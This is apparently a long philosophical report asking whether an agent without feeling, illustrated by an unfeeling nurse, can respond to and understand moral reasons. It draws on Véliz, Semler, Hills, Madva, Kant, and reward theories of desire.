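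Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, objected that earlier studies had used too narrow a range of harms, most of them from the schoolyard. They asked adults about other kinds of harm. In one case, an officer whipped a sailor who had been drunk on watch, either today or three hundred years ago. In another, instructors physically abused trainee commandos in a mock interrogation, which the Pentagon either did or did not forbid. Many participants changed their answers depending on the date or the Pentagon's rule, though the victims suffered the same harm. Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, observes that the use of adult wrongdoers does not seem to explain the results, because two schoolyard cases in the study produced similar ones.

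Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza replied that people do treat harm as wrong regardless of authority when they think it also involves injustice or violates someone's rights. The trainees presumably volunteered, and a participant might think that rough training could save their lives. If she takes the Pentagon's permission as a sign that there was a good reason for the abuse, she is considering a possible defeater, without necessarily thinking that the Pentagon can make cruelty right. *On the Morality of Harm*, by Stich, Fessler and Kelly, answered the criticism. A later study in Seoul and Los Angeles, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, used clearer wrongs, such as theft and unprovoked battery. Participants still judged them more leniently if they happened far away or long ago, or with the consent of local authorities. A good reason for these acts is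 harder to imagine, though some participants may have tried to infer one.

The pattern that Turiel associated with morality also appears where there is little or no harm. Nichols (2002) found that people distinguish disgusting acts, such as spitting at the table, from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that they distinguish moral violations. Harm doesn't always produce the pattern either, so the test doesn't mark a clean boundary between two kinds of norm.

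The question about authority can still be useful if the interviewer also asks why. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes a boy, B.W., born with a malformation in a frontal part of the brain. He said that one should not punch someone in the face because it would cause pain, and should not break a playground swing because one might get detention. The first reason is moral and the second is prudential. But he could have simply learned to say that pain was the reason, so interviews need to be checked against what people do when nobody will find out.

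### Criticising the teacher

A learner who has understood the lesson can apply it to the person who taught it. The nurse might tell her supervisor that he is hurting a patient, or that he was wrong to reprimand a colleague who had stopped in time. Someone who only avoids what the supervisor punishes has no obvious basis for saying that the supervisor punished the wrong thing. The young children in Railton's examples who objected to harmful rules did have a basis, because they pointed to the harm.

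Criticism is especially good evidence of responding to a reason when the critic loses something by it and gains nothing. On wards where managers praise staff who speak up, a prudent nurse would speak up often. Silence is harder to interpret, since a nurse who says nothing to a bullying supervisor may see exactly what he is doing wrong but be afraid of him. If she does criticise him, it may be because she dislikes him, so it would help to know whether she makes the same complaint about a supervisor she likes.

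### Feeling is a separate question

None of these tests measures what the learner feels. Whether a response is felt and whether it tracks a reason are separate questions, and their answers can be combined in four ways:

| | Conditioned | Reason-tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | A boy feels dread when he raises his fist, because his father used to smack him for it. He does not think about his sister. | A nurse winces at a patient's pain and stops because she is hurting him. She would carry on if the wound could not wait. |
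| Unfelt | A nurse stops whenever a hand tightens, out of routine. She feels nothing and does not think about pain. | The nurse on the burns ward infers that she is hurting a patient and stops for that reason, though she feels nothing. |

The boy's dread shows that responding to a moral reason takes more than feeling something. The nurse with the routine shows that a lack of feeling would not make a response rational or principled. Animal studies give her case some support. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report that rats that have learned what a punished press causes show little freezing or other bodily disturbance. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* describes animals that keep avoiding a threat after their fear responses have faded. These findings are about the animals' bodies and behaviour, and they leave open what the animals felt.

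The lower right-hand cell is the disputed one. We can describe a nurse who responds to pain as a reason without any feeling, but such a nurse may not be possible. Perhaps an outcome can guide an agent only if the agent has felt how bad it is.

Experiments on rats give this idea some support. In studies that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats that had become ill once after drinking sucrose kept pressing a lever for it unless they were first allowed to taste it again. They apparently had to discover by tasting that it was now unpleasant. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats worked less for a food after a single illness even without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues tried to explain the difference by making rats perform two actions in a fixed order to get sucrose. After one illness, the rats did less of the second action straight away, but less of the first only if they had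 tasted the sucrose again.

The students in the shock experiment stopped pressing the pedal once they heard that the electrode was disconnected, without having to feel anything new. But they had all felt the shock before, so the experiment does not show whether an agent that had never felt anything could care about an outcome.

### Does a history of training disqualify a response?

Nearly everyone learns about right and wrong partly through correction, so if a history of training disqualified a response, hardly anyone would respond to a moral reason. The more serious worry is that the boy may only do what he was trained to do, and that it is a coincidence that moral reasons favour it. His father scolded him for cruelty, but another father might have scolded him for kindness, and the boy would have learned that just as well.

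A child who learns arithmetic from a good teacher is lucky to have that teacher, but it isn't luck each time she adds correctly. She can also check her sums and find mistakes in her teacher's. A trained moral agent would be in a similar position if something besides a teacher's approval kept the agent's responses in line with moral reasons.

The worry may also be more about responsibility than responsiveness. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent has to respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. On this view, an artificial system could respond to moral reasons and still not be responsible for what it does, because designed systems generally lack autonomy. Gudmunsen allows that some special designs might avoid this problem.

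### Dretske on why learning matters

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), argued that the content of an internal state comes to explain behaviour through learning. He began with the puzzle that the meaning of a brain state might make no difference to what the state causes. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, for example, but the meaning of the words she sings has nothing to do with it.

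Dretske's answer starts from the idea that one thing can indicate another, as smoke indicates fire. Suppose that early in the nurse's training a brain state, N, occurs when a patient is in pain but doesn't affect what she does. Her supervisor then corrects her whenever she continues despite someone's pain, and N comes to make her stop. If N had occurred at random, stopping in response to it would not have spared her any reprimands, and the connection would not have formed. So N's indicating pain helps to explain why it now makes her stop. N has also acquired the function of indicating pain, so it can be in error, as when a man's cramped hand sets it off though he isn't in pain.

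Dretske contrasted this with inborn reflexes. A moth dives when it hears a bat because natural selection wired its ancestors that way, and nothing this moth has learned explains the wiring. On his account, training makes it possible for an individual to act as she does because of what her internal states mean. Training also answers part of the worry about luck, since the match between the nurse's stopping and her patients' pain produced the connection.

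But N indicated an approaching reprimand as well as pain, and the nurse learned to stop because of the reprimands. A rat at a lever can meet Dretske's condition too. His account explains how a state that means "pain" could make the nurse stop, but it doesn't show that the pain matters to her except as a sign of trouble. A boy whose father scolded him for kindness would have internal states that explained his behaviour in the same way. Dretske's account removes one coincidence, but whether someone learns to respond well still depends on the luck of having a good teacher.

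His account also has an odd consequence for an exact physical copy of the nurse created by a freak accident. The copy would stop when a patient was in pain, but the meaning of her brain states could not yet explain why, because she would have no history of learning. Kasirzadeh and McGeer hold that such a copy would have the same abilities as the original, although a living creature would need practice to keep them. Patients would be equally safe with either nurse, but the copy's responses would fit their pain by pure chance, whereas the original's training explains why hers do.

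### Aristotle and McDowell on upbringing

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people acquire virtues by practice, and that we become just by doing just acts, as people become builders by building. He then asks how anyone can do just acts without already being just. He replies that someone can write a correct sentence without knowing grammar, either by chance or because somebody told her what to write. To do a just act as a just person would, the agent must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and stable character.

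These conditions address the worry about luck. A beginner may do the right thing by luck or under instruction, and training is supposed to turn her into someone who chooses it knowingly. Aristotle recognised that training can fail. He says that most people refrain from bad acts because they fear punishment, not because the acts are shameful. He does not fully explain how repetition takes someone from obeying to choosing an act for its own sake. The boy could practise not hitting his sister for years and still hold back only because his father would punish him.

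Aristotle would also have had doubts about the nurse. He wanted upbringing to train pleasure and pain, and said that a person who takes no joy in fine actions is not good. But he thought that someone can fall short of virtue and still do what reason requires. Self-controlled people do this when they act rightly in spite of bad desires, though the nurse is unlike them too, since she has no such desires to overcome.

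John McDowell develops Aristotle's idea. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which no set of rules can fully capture. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argues that upbringing gives people a "second nature" by opening their eyes to reasons that were there anyway. A good upbringing enables a nurse to see that a patient's pain is a reason to stop. Her training doesn't undermine her claim to see this, just as learning to read music doesn't undermine someone's claim to see that a note is a B flat. McDowell also thinks that seeing such a requirement properly involves being moved by it. The nurse may still meet this condition, because she is moved to stop although she feels nothing.

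However, a bad upbringing can also feel like having one's eyes opened. A boy raised among people who despise outsiders may think he simply sees how little outsiders' pain matters. McDowell answers that people have to keep examining their own outlook, though they can do so only from within it, like sailors repairing their ship at sea. The trained agent can therefore check what she has learned, as the child can check her sums, but she may miss some mistakes.

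Well into the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because they had been taught that newborns barely felt pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who had a strong painkiller during surgery showed much smaller stress responses than those who did not. Doctors already believed that a patient's pain was a reason to relieve it, and they used evidence like this to argue that they had been overlooking newborns' pain. A nurse who had learned to treat pain as a reason to act could have followed this argument and asked for pain relief for the next baby, whereas one who had learned only to avoid what her ward punished would have had no reason to change until the ward did.

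## Can someone who feels nothing understand why an act is wrong?

A nurse could follow the evidence that newborns feel pain, and ask for pain relief for the next baby, without feeling anything herself. Some philosophers would say she still doesn't understand what is wrong with hurting a baby, though they disagree about what she is missing.

### Why feeling might be necessary

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines someone who asks another person to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that stepping off would count as responding to that reason if the other person had never felt pain. On this view, people must know from experience what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it. They need not have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Memories of pleasure and pain serve as an "internal moral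 lab" in which people imagine what their acts would do to others.

Véliz argues that an agent that feels nothing has to rely on proxies. A programmer might instruct a machine not to make people frown or cry, but sometimes making a child cry is right, as when a doctor vaccinates her. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but would then need another for the next unexpected case.

The nurse on the burns ward also began with proxies for pain, such as a fixed jaw and a clenched hand. But nobody feels another person's pain directly, so even a sympathetic nurse has to rely on signs. The objection is a good one against relying on a fixed list of signs, but it is weaker against someone who knows what the signs indicate and can ask the patient when they mislead her.

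The nurse also meets Véliz's basic requirement, because she has felt pain. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno requires more. In a 2016 argument that Semler reports, he holds that we can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if we have mastered the skill of judging when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares it with the concept "red". A blind woman with a device that measures the light coming from whatever she touches could identify red things correctly and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she could not grasp why some colours go with happiness or calm, because those connections depend on how the colours look. Someone without moral emotions would have a similar gap in her grasp of wrongness.

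Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, develops a related view from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that seeing other people accurately requires "just and loving" attention to them. Denham imagines someone with brain damage who sees lines and colours but can't see them as a picture of anything. He could still identify a painted tree by looking up its coordinates in a very long book. Similarly, someone who couldn't hear that a chord was consonant could learn which combinations of notes to call consonant. Both would often be right, but they would be inferring what others see or hear.

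Denham thinks people can make moral judgements either by applying learned rules or by being moved by another person's distress. A child may first repeat what adults call naughty, and then apply rules to new cases, such as the rule that it is naughty to make the baby cry. Later, if all goes well, the child is moved by the baby's distress as they see it. Denham calls judgements made this way "basic", and argues that nobody fully understands moral requirements without being able to make some basic judgements. A "distress egocentrist" can't make them, because his idea of another person's suffering leaves out what it is like for the sufferer. He may still identify the suffering correctly, and even pass verbal tests of recognising it.

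The nurse seems to fit this description, at least when she reads a patient's hand and jaw. But Denham defines basic judgements partly by the response that produces them, so by definition people who make them are moved. That doesn't show that someone who judges in another way fails to understand, a claim for which Denham relies on studies of psychopathy. The picture-reading example suggests a practical disadvantage instead. The man with the book would struggle with an unfamiliar style of painting, and the nurse might struggle with an unfamiliar kind of suffering.

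These three arguments have different implications for the nurse. She has felt pain, so she meets that requirement, but she may lack the moral emotions that Rodogno has in mind, and she lacks the response to distress that Denham describes. A memory of pain may not be enough for Véliz either, since *Moral zombies* also says that people with psychopathy can't appreciate morality, and they can feel pain.

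### Semler's reply

Semler replies by going through the abilities that moral agency requires and asking whether each one needs consciousness. After arguing that an agent can act intentionally without consciousness, Semler turns to concepts. A person can have the concept of sandpaper, and know that sandpaper is rough, without having touched any. In the same way, someone who had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. People already think about each other's pain without feeling it, so Semler sees no reason why an agent would need to experience pain to have moral obligations. However, whether such an agent could know that causing pain is bad is disputed. Véliz could accept that an unfeeling agent would know the sentence "causing pain is bad" but deny that the agent would understand it.

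Semler then divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts, starting with sensitivity to morally relevant features. People can see that someone is in pain, learn it from a friend, or work it out from what they know about the nervous system. For Semler, what matters is that the agent gets the information.

The next part is recognising those features as reasons. Aleks can walk home by a quick route, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a slower one, on which he would hurt nobody. Being sensitive to the injury means noticing that it is morally relevant, while recognising it as a reason means also counting it against the quick route. Semler argues that this recognition requires beliefs and desires, but that neither has to be felt. Few people feel anything when they believe that Switzerland is a country, yet the belief may lead them to pack a passport.

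The third part is control. For example, an agent dividing money between two people should divide it differently on learning that one had stolen from the other. Véliz objects that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it feels the reason's pull. Semler answers that people often decide well without feeling that pull, or when fear or self-interest pulls them the wrong way. These examples show that a person need not feel the pull every time, but not that someone who had never felt it could have learned to weigh reasons.

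Semler treats understanding separately from weighing reasons, because someone could weigh reasons correctly by following a rulebook without grasping why its rules were right. Semler argues that understanding always goes beyond one's own experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally. Mel, who has been sad, should not assume that this means she understands depression. And people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. But everyone in these examples has felt something, so a person thinking about an octopus in pain can at least draw on the fact that pain is awful.

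Semler acknowledges in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the claim that one could exist is to that extent speculative. Semler concludes that defenders of a consciousness requirement must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and what feeling a little pain would add.

The closest human cases are people born unable to feel physical pain. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked such patients to judge other people's pain. The patients did about as well as a comparison group when judging verbal descriptions of painful events and photographs of faces. But when they watched videos of injuries that didn't show the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower and less consistently. They seemed to know a good deal about pain but to misjudge it when the usual signs were missing. However,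 these patients had emotions and could suffer in other ways, so they don't show what an agent without any feelings could understand.

### What people born blind know about colour

Psychologists have studied what blind people know about colour, so we can check Rodogno's comparison more directly. Semler predicts that the blind woman could learn that blue makes people feel calm, and could guess from the colour of blood and fire that red suggests anger. The psychologist Marina Bedny, quoted by the National Eye Institute (2021), describes an opposing intuition that goes back to John Locke. On that view, a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but would lack any deeper understanding of colour.

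*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed fairly well about everything except colour. Colour was the feature that sighted people could most easily put into words, so blind people should have found it easy if they had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions. Their mistakes suggested that they were inferring an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. Such inferences can miss details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups said elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people said bears are larger than cows.

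A follow-up study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), distinguished knowing an object's colour from understanding why it has one. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they explained their answers in similar ways. Both groups also made similar predictions about invented objects, based on whether an object was natural or manufactured and whether its colour mattered to its use. These results are nearly the reverse of Locke's intuition, because the blind participants tended to miss the sort of fact he thought they could memorise.

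Rodogno might reply that his blind woman could do all of this and still miss the connections that depend on how colours look. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) tested a similar connection in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, for no obvious reason. People blind from early in life made the same judgement, but less strongly. People can evidently pick up some of the association from others without sight. The rest may depend on seeing colours, or blind people may have had fewer chances to learn it.

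If moral knowledge is similar, a nurse who feels nothing should have more trouble with isolated facts about what hurts than with reasons. Some people with damaged nerves find the touch of a bed sheet agonising. She would probably have to learn this from a patient or a colleague, but so would a nurse who had felt only ordinary pain. Once the first nurse knew it, she could work out why she should keep the sheet off such a patient's legs.

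This comparison has two problems. First, the blind participants lived among sighted people who talked about colour all the time, and they had other senses and ordinary feelings to draw on. Second, pain may be a harder case than colour. A person can explain why stop signs share a colour without knowing what red looks like, but the way pain feels seems to be a large part of why it is bad, so someone who didn't know how pain feels might be missing part of the explanation.

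### Hills's six abilities

This report has not yet defined "understanding." The philosopher Alison Hills defines it in a 2009 paper on moral testimony. In one of her examples, a woman believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend has told her so. Hills thinks the woman may know that it is wrong but doesn't understand why. To understand why, she would need six abilities, which Semler lists. The list below gives each ability and what it would require of the nurse.

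| Ability | What the nurse would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong | Follow her supervisor's point that the man was in pain and could have had more pain relief first |
| Explain it in her own words | Tell a student why she stopped, without reciting what her supervisor said |
| Conclude that the act is wrong from the reason | Conclude that she shouldn't go on, once she learns that he is in avoidable pain |
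| Do the same in a similar case | Conclude that she shouldn't leave a patient undressed with the curtain open, once she learns that it humiliates him |
| Give the right reason, if told that the act is wrong | Name the man's pain, and not his relatives' complaint, when told only that she should have stopped |
| Do the same in a similar case | Name the patient's humiliation, when told only that she should have closed the curtain |

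The nurse who stops from habit when a hand tightens has few of these abilities. The nurse who infers that the man is in pain has the first and third, and could well have the second and fifth. The curtain is harder for her, particularly if nobody has ever corrected her about it and she has never been ashamed of anything, because humiliation doesn't look much like pain. She could still notice that patients pull the sheet up when someone walks past, ask one of them why, and conclude that people badly want to avoid being exposed, as they do pain, though a nurse who blushes easily might close the curtain at once.

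None of the six abilities is defined in terms of feeling, and Semler argues that none requires it. But they all concern the link between a reason and a conclusion. Véliz could accept that an agent had all six and still deny that it understood the reason (that the man is in pain), because it didn't know what pain was. This objection doesn't apply to the nurse, who has felt pain, but it would apply to an agent that had never felt anything.

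Having all six abilities wouldn't make the nurse a good person, either. The prudent nurse who fears a complaint may understand exactly why hurting the man is wrong and could explain it well to a student.

### Sliwa's rival view

In a 2017 paper that Semler discusses, Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills and others with similar accounts confuse having moral understanding with being able to put it into words. An experienced nurse may see a colleague's joke fall flat with a frightened patient and know that it was unkind, but struggle to explain why. Sliwa holds that moral understanding consists in knowing right from wrong, so this nurse has it.

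Sliwa thinks that feelings give people a more complete idea of what makes an act wrong. Someone whose friend betrays him may come to see more clearly what is bad about disloyalty. But feeling is only one way to acquire moral understanding, so a person who lacked feeling could still acquire it in other ways. Semler accepts that an unfeeling agent's understanding might be less rich, but holds that it could be rich enough for moral agency.

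Whether it is rich enough may depend on the decision. To choose between an hour of severe pain and a small risk of infection, the nurse needs to know how bad the pain would be. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like. Someone who has never been hurt will find it difficult to judge how much, but the nurse could ask her patients what they would accept to avoid the pain. If a man would rather risk an infection than have another dressing change without morphine, she has learned roughly how bad the pain is for him. A colleague who once had burns might have known without asking, or might have assumed too quickly that his were like hers.

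### Levy against Madva

Philosophers also disagree about the broader question of whether an agent needs phenomenal consciousness to be morally responsible. Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that it doesn't. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva 2019) reconstructs his argument, which relies on zombies, hypothetical beings that experience nothing but can do everything humans can, including deliberating and controlling themselves. On this argument, something that humans can do is enough for moral responsibility, and zombies can do it too, so phenomenal consciousness isn't necessary.

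Madva thinks the first step assumes what Levy needs to prove. If forgiving or apologising involves feeling something, zombies can't do everything that humans can do, however well they imitate it. Madva imagines Zed, who has periods when he acts normally but experiences nothing. During one of them, he tearfully tells an old friend that he is deeply sorry. If the friend found out, they might well feel cheated and want to have the conversation again. Madva also imagines Vera, who behaves normally but enjoys blame the way other people enjoy praise, and is stung by praise. Madva's intuition is that she is less responsible for what she does than other people are. Many people share the broader intuition that responsibility depends on feeling. In experiments by Joshua Shepherd that Madva cites, participants tended to say that humanlike machines would be responsible for behaving badly if they had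 sensations, but not otherwise.

Zed's case casts more doubt on his apology than on his understanding. He may know perfectly well what he did and why it was wrong, but his friend would still want him to have felt sorry. Madva also questions whether a zombie understands, asking how it could be to blame for hurting someone's feelings if it doesn't understand what feelings are. Levy writes elsewhere that emotion helps people reason by drawing their attention to some options and away from others. Madva accepts that an unfelt signal might direct attention in the same way, but doubts that it would have the same moral significance.

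Levy thinks consciousness doesn't matter because it makes no difference to what an agent can do, whereas the opponent Madva describes thinks consciousness obviously matters and so must make a difference. Neither has an argument that would persuade the other, and Madva admits that both positions eventually rest on intuition.

We also can't learn much about the nurse from the zombie. A zombie has all six of Hills's abilities because philosophers stipulate that it does whatever a human does, so the example doesn't show whether someone could acquire those abilities without feeling. The nurse had to acquire them, and she doesn't function exactly like her colleagues, since she doesn't wince and for years she misread silence.

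### More information, or the same information sooner?

Both sides agree that feeling is useful. Semler says that without it people might find it hard to notice a moral problem and act in time. If a colleague winces and stops as soon as the man's jaw tightens, but the nurse needs three seconds to work out what that means, the man is in pain three seconds longer with the nurse. That gives him good reason to prefer the colleague, but the nurse may understand equally well why hurting him is wrong.

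Véliz and Rodogno need the stronger claim that feeling teaches something no amount of time, testimony or reasoning could teach. A thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson illustrates the issue. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something when she first sees red. Others, including David Lewis, have argued that she gains no information, only abilities such as picturing red and recognising it on sight.

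Suppose Mary knows everything that science and other people can tell her about pain, but has never felt any. One day she burns her hand. If Lewis is right about this case too, she can now imagine other people's burns and recognise them faster, but she has no new fact to reason from. If he is wrong, she has learned what pain is like, but that may or may not change her moral judgements. She might already have thought burning someone was terrible, and still think so. If she decided it was far worse than she had supposed, Véliz could say that she had finally understood, while Semler could say that she had given too little weight to what people had already told her they would do to avoid being burned.

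## What moves an agent to act on a moral reason if not feeling?

Before she burned her own hand, Mary might have judged that burning someone is terrible and still done nothing to prevent it. Hume thought reason alone could never make anyone act. If he was right, the nurse who stops the dressing change must be moved by something besides her belief that she is hurting the man. Philosophers disagree about whether it has to be a feeling.

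### Does a moral judgement have to motivate?

Motivational internalists say that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it. Externalists say that moral judgements usually come with motivation but need not. Their usual example is the amoralist, an imagined person who agrees that stealing is wrong but has no inclination to avoid it. Internalists reply that the amoralist is only reporting what other people call wrong.

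Internalists can accept that people sometimes fail to act on their moral judgments. Marcia, who stays on the couch when she ought to be driving to the airport, fits their view if she has some inclination to go but her depression outweighs it. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), even allows for people with no inclination at all, as long as we count them as irrational in that respect.

Internalists also need not say that the motivation is felt. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, gives the example of Allan Gibbard's theory, on which judging something rational means accepting a norm that permits it. Roughly, a person who accepts a norm must tend to act on it and be ready to defend it sincerely in discussion. A nurse could meet both conditions without any emotion. An internalist of this kind could say that the nurse's judgement that she ought to stop already includes the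 motivation to stop.

People with psychopathic traits look more like real amoralists. According to Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, theorists tend to agree that such people either cannot competently recognise moral reasons or cannot competently respond to them. Which it is matters a great deal to internalists, but the argument about it easily becomes circular. Externalists count what a psychopath says about right and wrong as moral judgement because they don't think moral judgement requires motivation, while internalists refuse to count it because they think it does.

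In a 2016 paper in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Victor Kumar treats moral judgement as a natural kind whose typical features researchers have to discover, as they might with a disease. He takes these features from work on the moral/conventional distinction, such as treating a wrong as serious and independent of authority. Motivation isn't among them, so using them doesn't favour either side of the debate over internalism. By this standard, people with psychopathy have only part of the capacity for moral judgement, so they are not clear counterexamples to internalism.

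Kumar thinks internalists cannot explain why psychopaths have the moral deficits they do, and he does not conclude that internalism is true. If being motivated is part of judging, then saying that a psychopath isn't motivated because he doesn't really judge restates the deficit without giving its cause. Kumar's own criterion also has a weakness, because judgements about disgusting but harmless acts can meet it.

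The nurse is no counterexample to internalism, because she stops when a patient is in pain. She also seems to pass Kumar's test, provided she would think it wrong to hurt the man needlessly even if her supervisor permitted it. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, adds that the people who have seemed to refute internalism often lack motivation in matters of prudence as well as morality. The nurse as described is motivated in both, since she also goes to the dentist when she should. We still have to explain where her motivation comes from.

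### Duty, and respect for it

Kant answers that recognising what she owes the man can move her to act. Hildebrand defends a version of this view in *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse*. He reads Kantian compassion as the ability to understand what makes other people suffer or do well, together with a commitment to act for their good. Feelings can help with that understanding, but they can also mislead. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jurors' sympathy for a white woman, mixed with prejudice, leads them to convict an innocent black man. In other cases feelings give no guidance. Few people can feel much for those whom climate change will harm in two hundred years, though they can still see that those people matter.

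Kant called the motive of duty "respect", and he admitted that respect is a feeling. In a footnote to the *Groundwork* he says that reason produces this feeling by itself, whereas inclination and fear come from outside influences. The *Critique of Practical Reason* describes it as partly painful, because recognising the moral law humbles a person's conceit. Commentators disagree about whether the feeling moves the agent. Some think it does, while others think that recognising the law's authority moves the agent and the feeling is only how this recognition registers in a human being.

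Kant's verdict on the nurse therefore depends on which feelings she lacks. If she lacks only sympathy, she is like his cold helper, and her act has moral worth when she stops out of duty. If she also lacks respect, Kant would be puzzled by her, since he says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that no human being is entirely without moral feeling and that someone who was would be morally dead. He also says that a being without sensibility, such as God, could not feel respect, because nothing in it would resist reason. A zombie nurse would fit neither description, as she could have competing goals, such as finishing her shift on time, without feeling anything about them.

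### Desires that nobody feels

A follower of Hume can accept that the nurse needs a desire but deny that desires have to be felt. On what philosophers sometimes call the standard theory, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Thea can want the marker without feeling the desire for it. She might want it only because she wants to share her knowledge, but Semler thinks she needn't feel that second desire either.

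If a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, the nurse has one, because she is disposed to act so that her patients aren't in pain. But this makes desires very easy to have. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy it, doesn't want to listen to anything, and can't say what is good about it. He has the disposition, but we would hardly say that it gives him a reason to turn on the radios, or even that it makes sense of what he is doing.

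Quinn thought the man needed to believe that something good would come of turning on radios. Declan Smithies thinks he needs to be disposed to feel pleasantly or unpleasantly about it. Mogensen argues that either is enough. The disagreement matters for the nurse, who could have the belief but not the feeling. If Quinn or Mogensen is right, her stopping makes sense, because she thinks that her patient's pain is bad and that going on would prolong it. A nurse who stops from habit whenever a hand tightens is much more like the man with the radios.

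Hume's followers might object that Quinn has put a judgement where there ought to be a desire. Mogensen answers that one mental state could be both. The nurse's judgement that her patient's pain counts against going on might also do everything a desire does, such as setting her a goal and keeping her working towards it when the supplies cupboard is locked. Mogensen points out that David Lewis and Michael Smith, two of the best-known defenders of the Humean theory, don't define desire by feeling.

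### Caring as a way of learning

Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* gives a more specific theory of intrinsic desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake. On this theory, to desire something intrinsically is to be organised so that representing it as having come about counts as a reward, in the technical sense of something that triggers a certain kind of learning. Intrinsic desires commonly cause actions and feelings, and affect what people notice and learn, but these are effects of the desire and not the desire itself.

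Pober retells Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, a beginning dancer whose more experienced partner smiles when he steps back at the right moment. If the smile, or the approval it expresses, produces a positive learning signal in Juan's brain, he becomes more likely to take that step again. The signal is also evidence of what he wants, plausibly his partner's approval. Arpaly and Schroeder describe aversions in the same way, using a parallel system for punishment.

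In the learning rule, an intrinsic desire or aversion determines what contributes directly to r. A boy whose r comes only from his father's anger has an aversion to that anger, but if his r also comes partly from his sister's crying, he has an aversion to her distress as well.

If this is right, someone can both learn from a reward signal and care about other people, because anybody who cares about anything has states that drive learning in this way. The question about the nurse is which events drive her learning. Suppose a colleague tells her, without any reproach, that a patient was in pain throughout yesterday's dressing change. The patient has gone home and nobody else will know. If that news is enough to make her soak the next dressing for longer, patients' pain itself is probably driving her learning. If only reproaches change how she works, she has an aversion to reproaches. Even then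 she might come to mind the pain itself, since, as Pober notes, something that at first merely predicts a reward can come to be desired for its own sake.

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory does not require the reward to be felt. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire*, explains that he follows neuroscientists, especially Kent Berridge, in separating the reward signal from pleasure. *Pleasure and Desire* goes further and claims that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut signals to lower parts of the brain that sugar or fat has arrived.

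In human beings, though, desires and feelings usually go together. According to Pober, Schroeder thinks that someone who wants to do her duty will feel a little better when she sees signs that she is doing it. If so, we should expect the nurse to feel slightly better when the man's hand relaxes. If she never does, that is some evidence that she has no intrinsic desire to spare him pain. It isn't conclusive, because on this theory the feeling is an effect of the desire and may fail to appear even when the desire is present.

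### Is a reward signal really a desire?

Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder have picked the wrong part of it. The system tracks both the reward an animal is receiving and the reward it expects. In an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light came on. At first their dopamine cells responded to getting the juice. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light instead. A desire has to come before its object to make anyone pursue that object, so Pober identifies desires with states that produce the expectation of reward.

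Pober illustrates this with Homer, who buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but then he finds it far too sweet. If desire depends on the reward received, Homer never wanted that chocolate bar, only a taste he wrongly believed it would have. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and was disappointed. Arpaly and Schroeder object that expectations, unlike desires, are true or false. Pober replies that their idea of desire is too narrow.

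Little in the nurse's case depends on who is right. On either view, a clenched hand can make her expect something bad, and we would still have to find out whether she expects the man's pain or a reprimand. But the difference matters for addiction, the hardest case for any theory of this kind.

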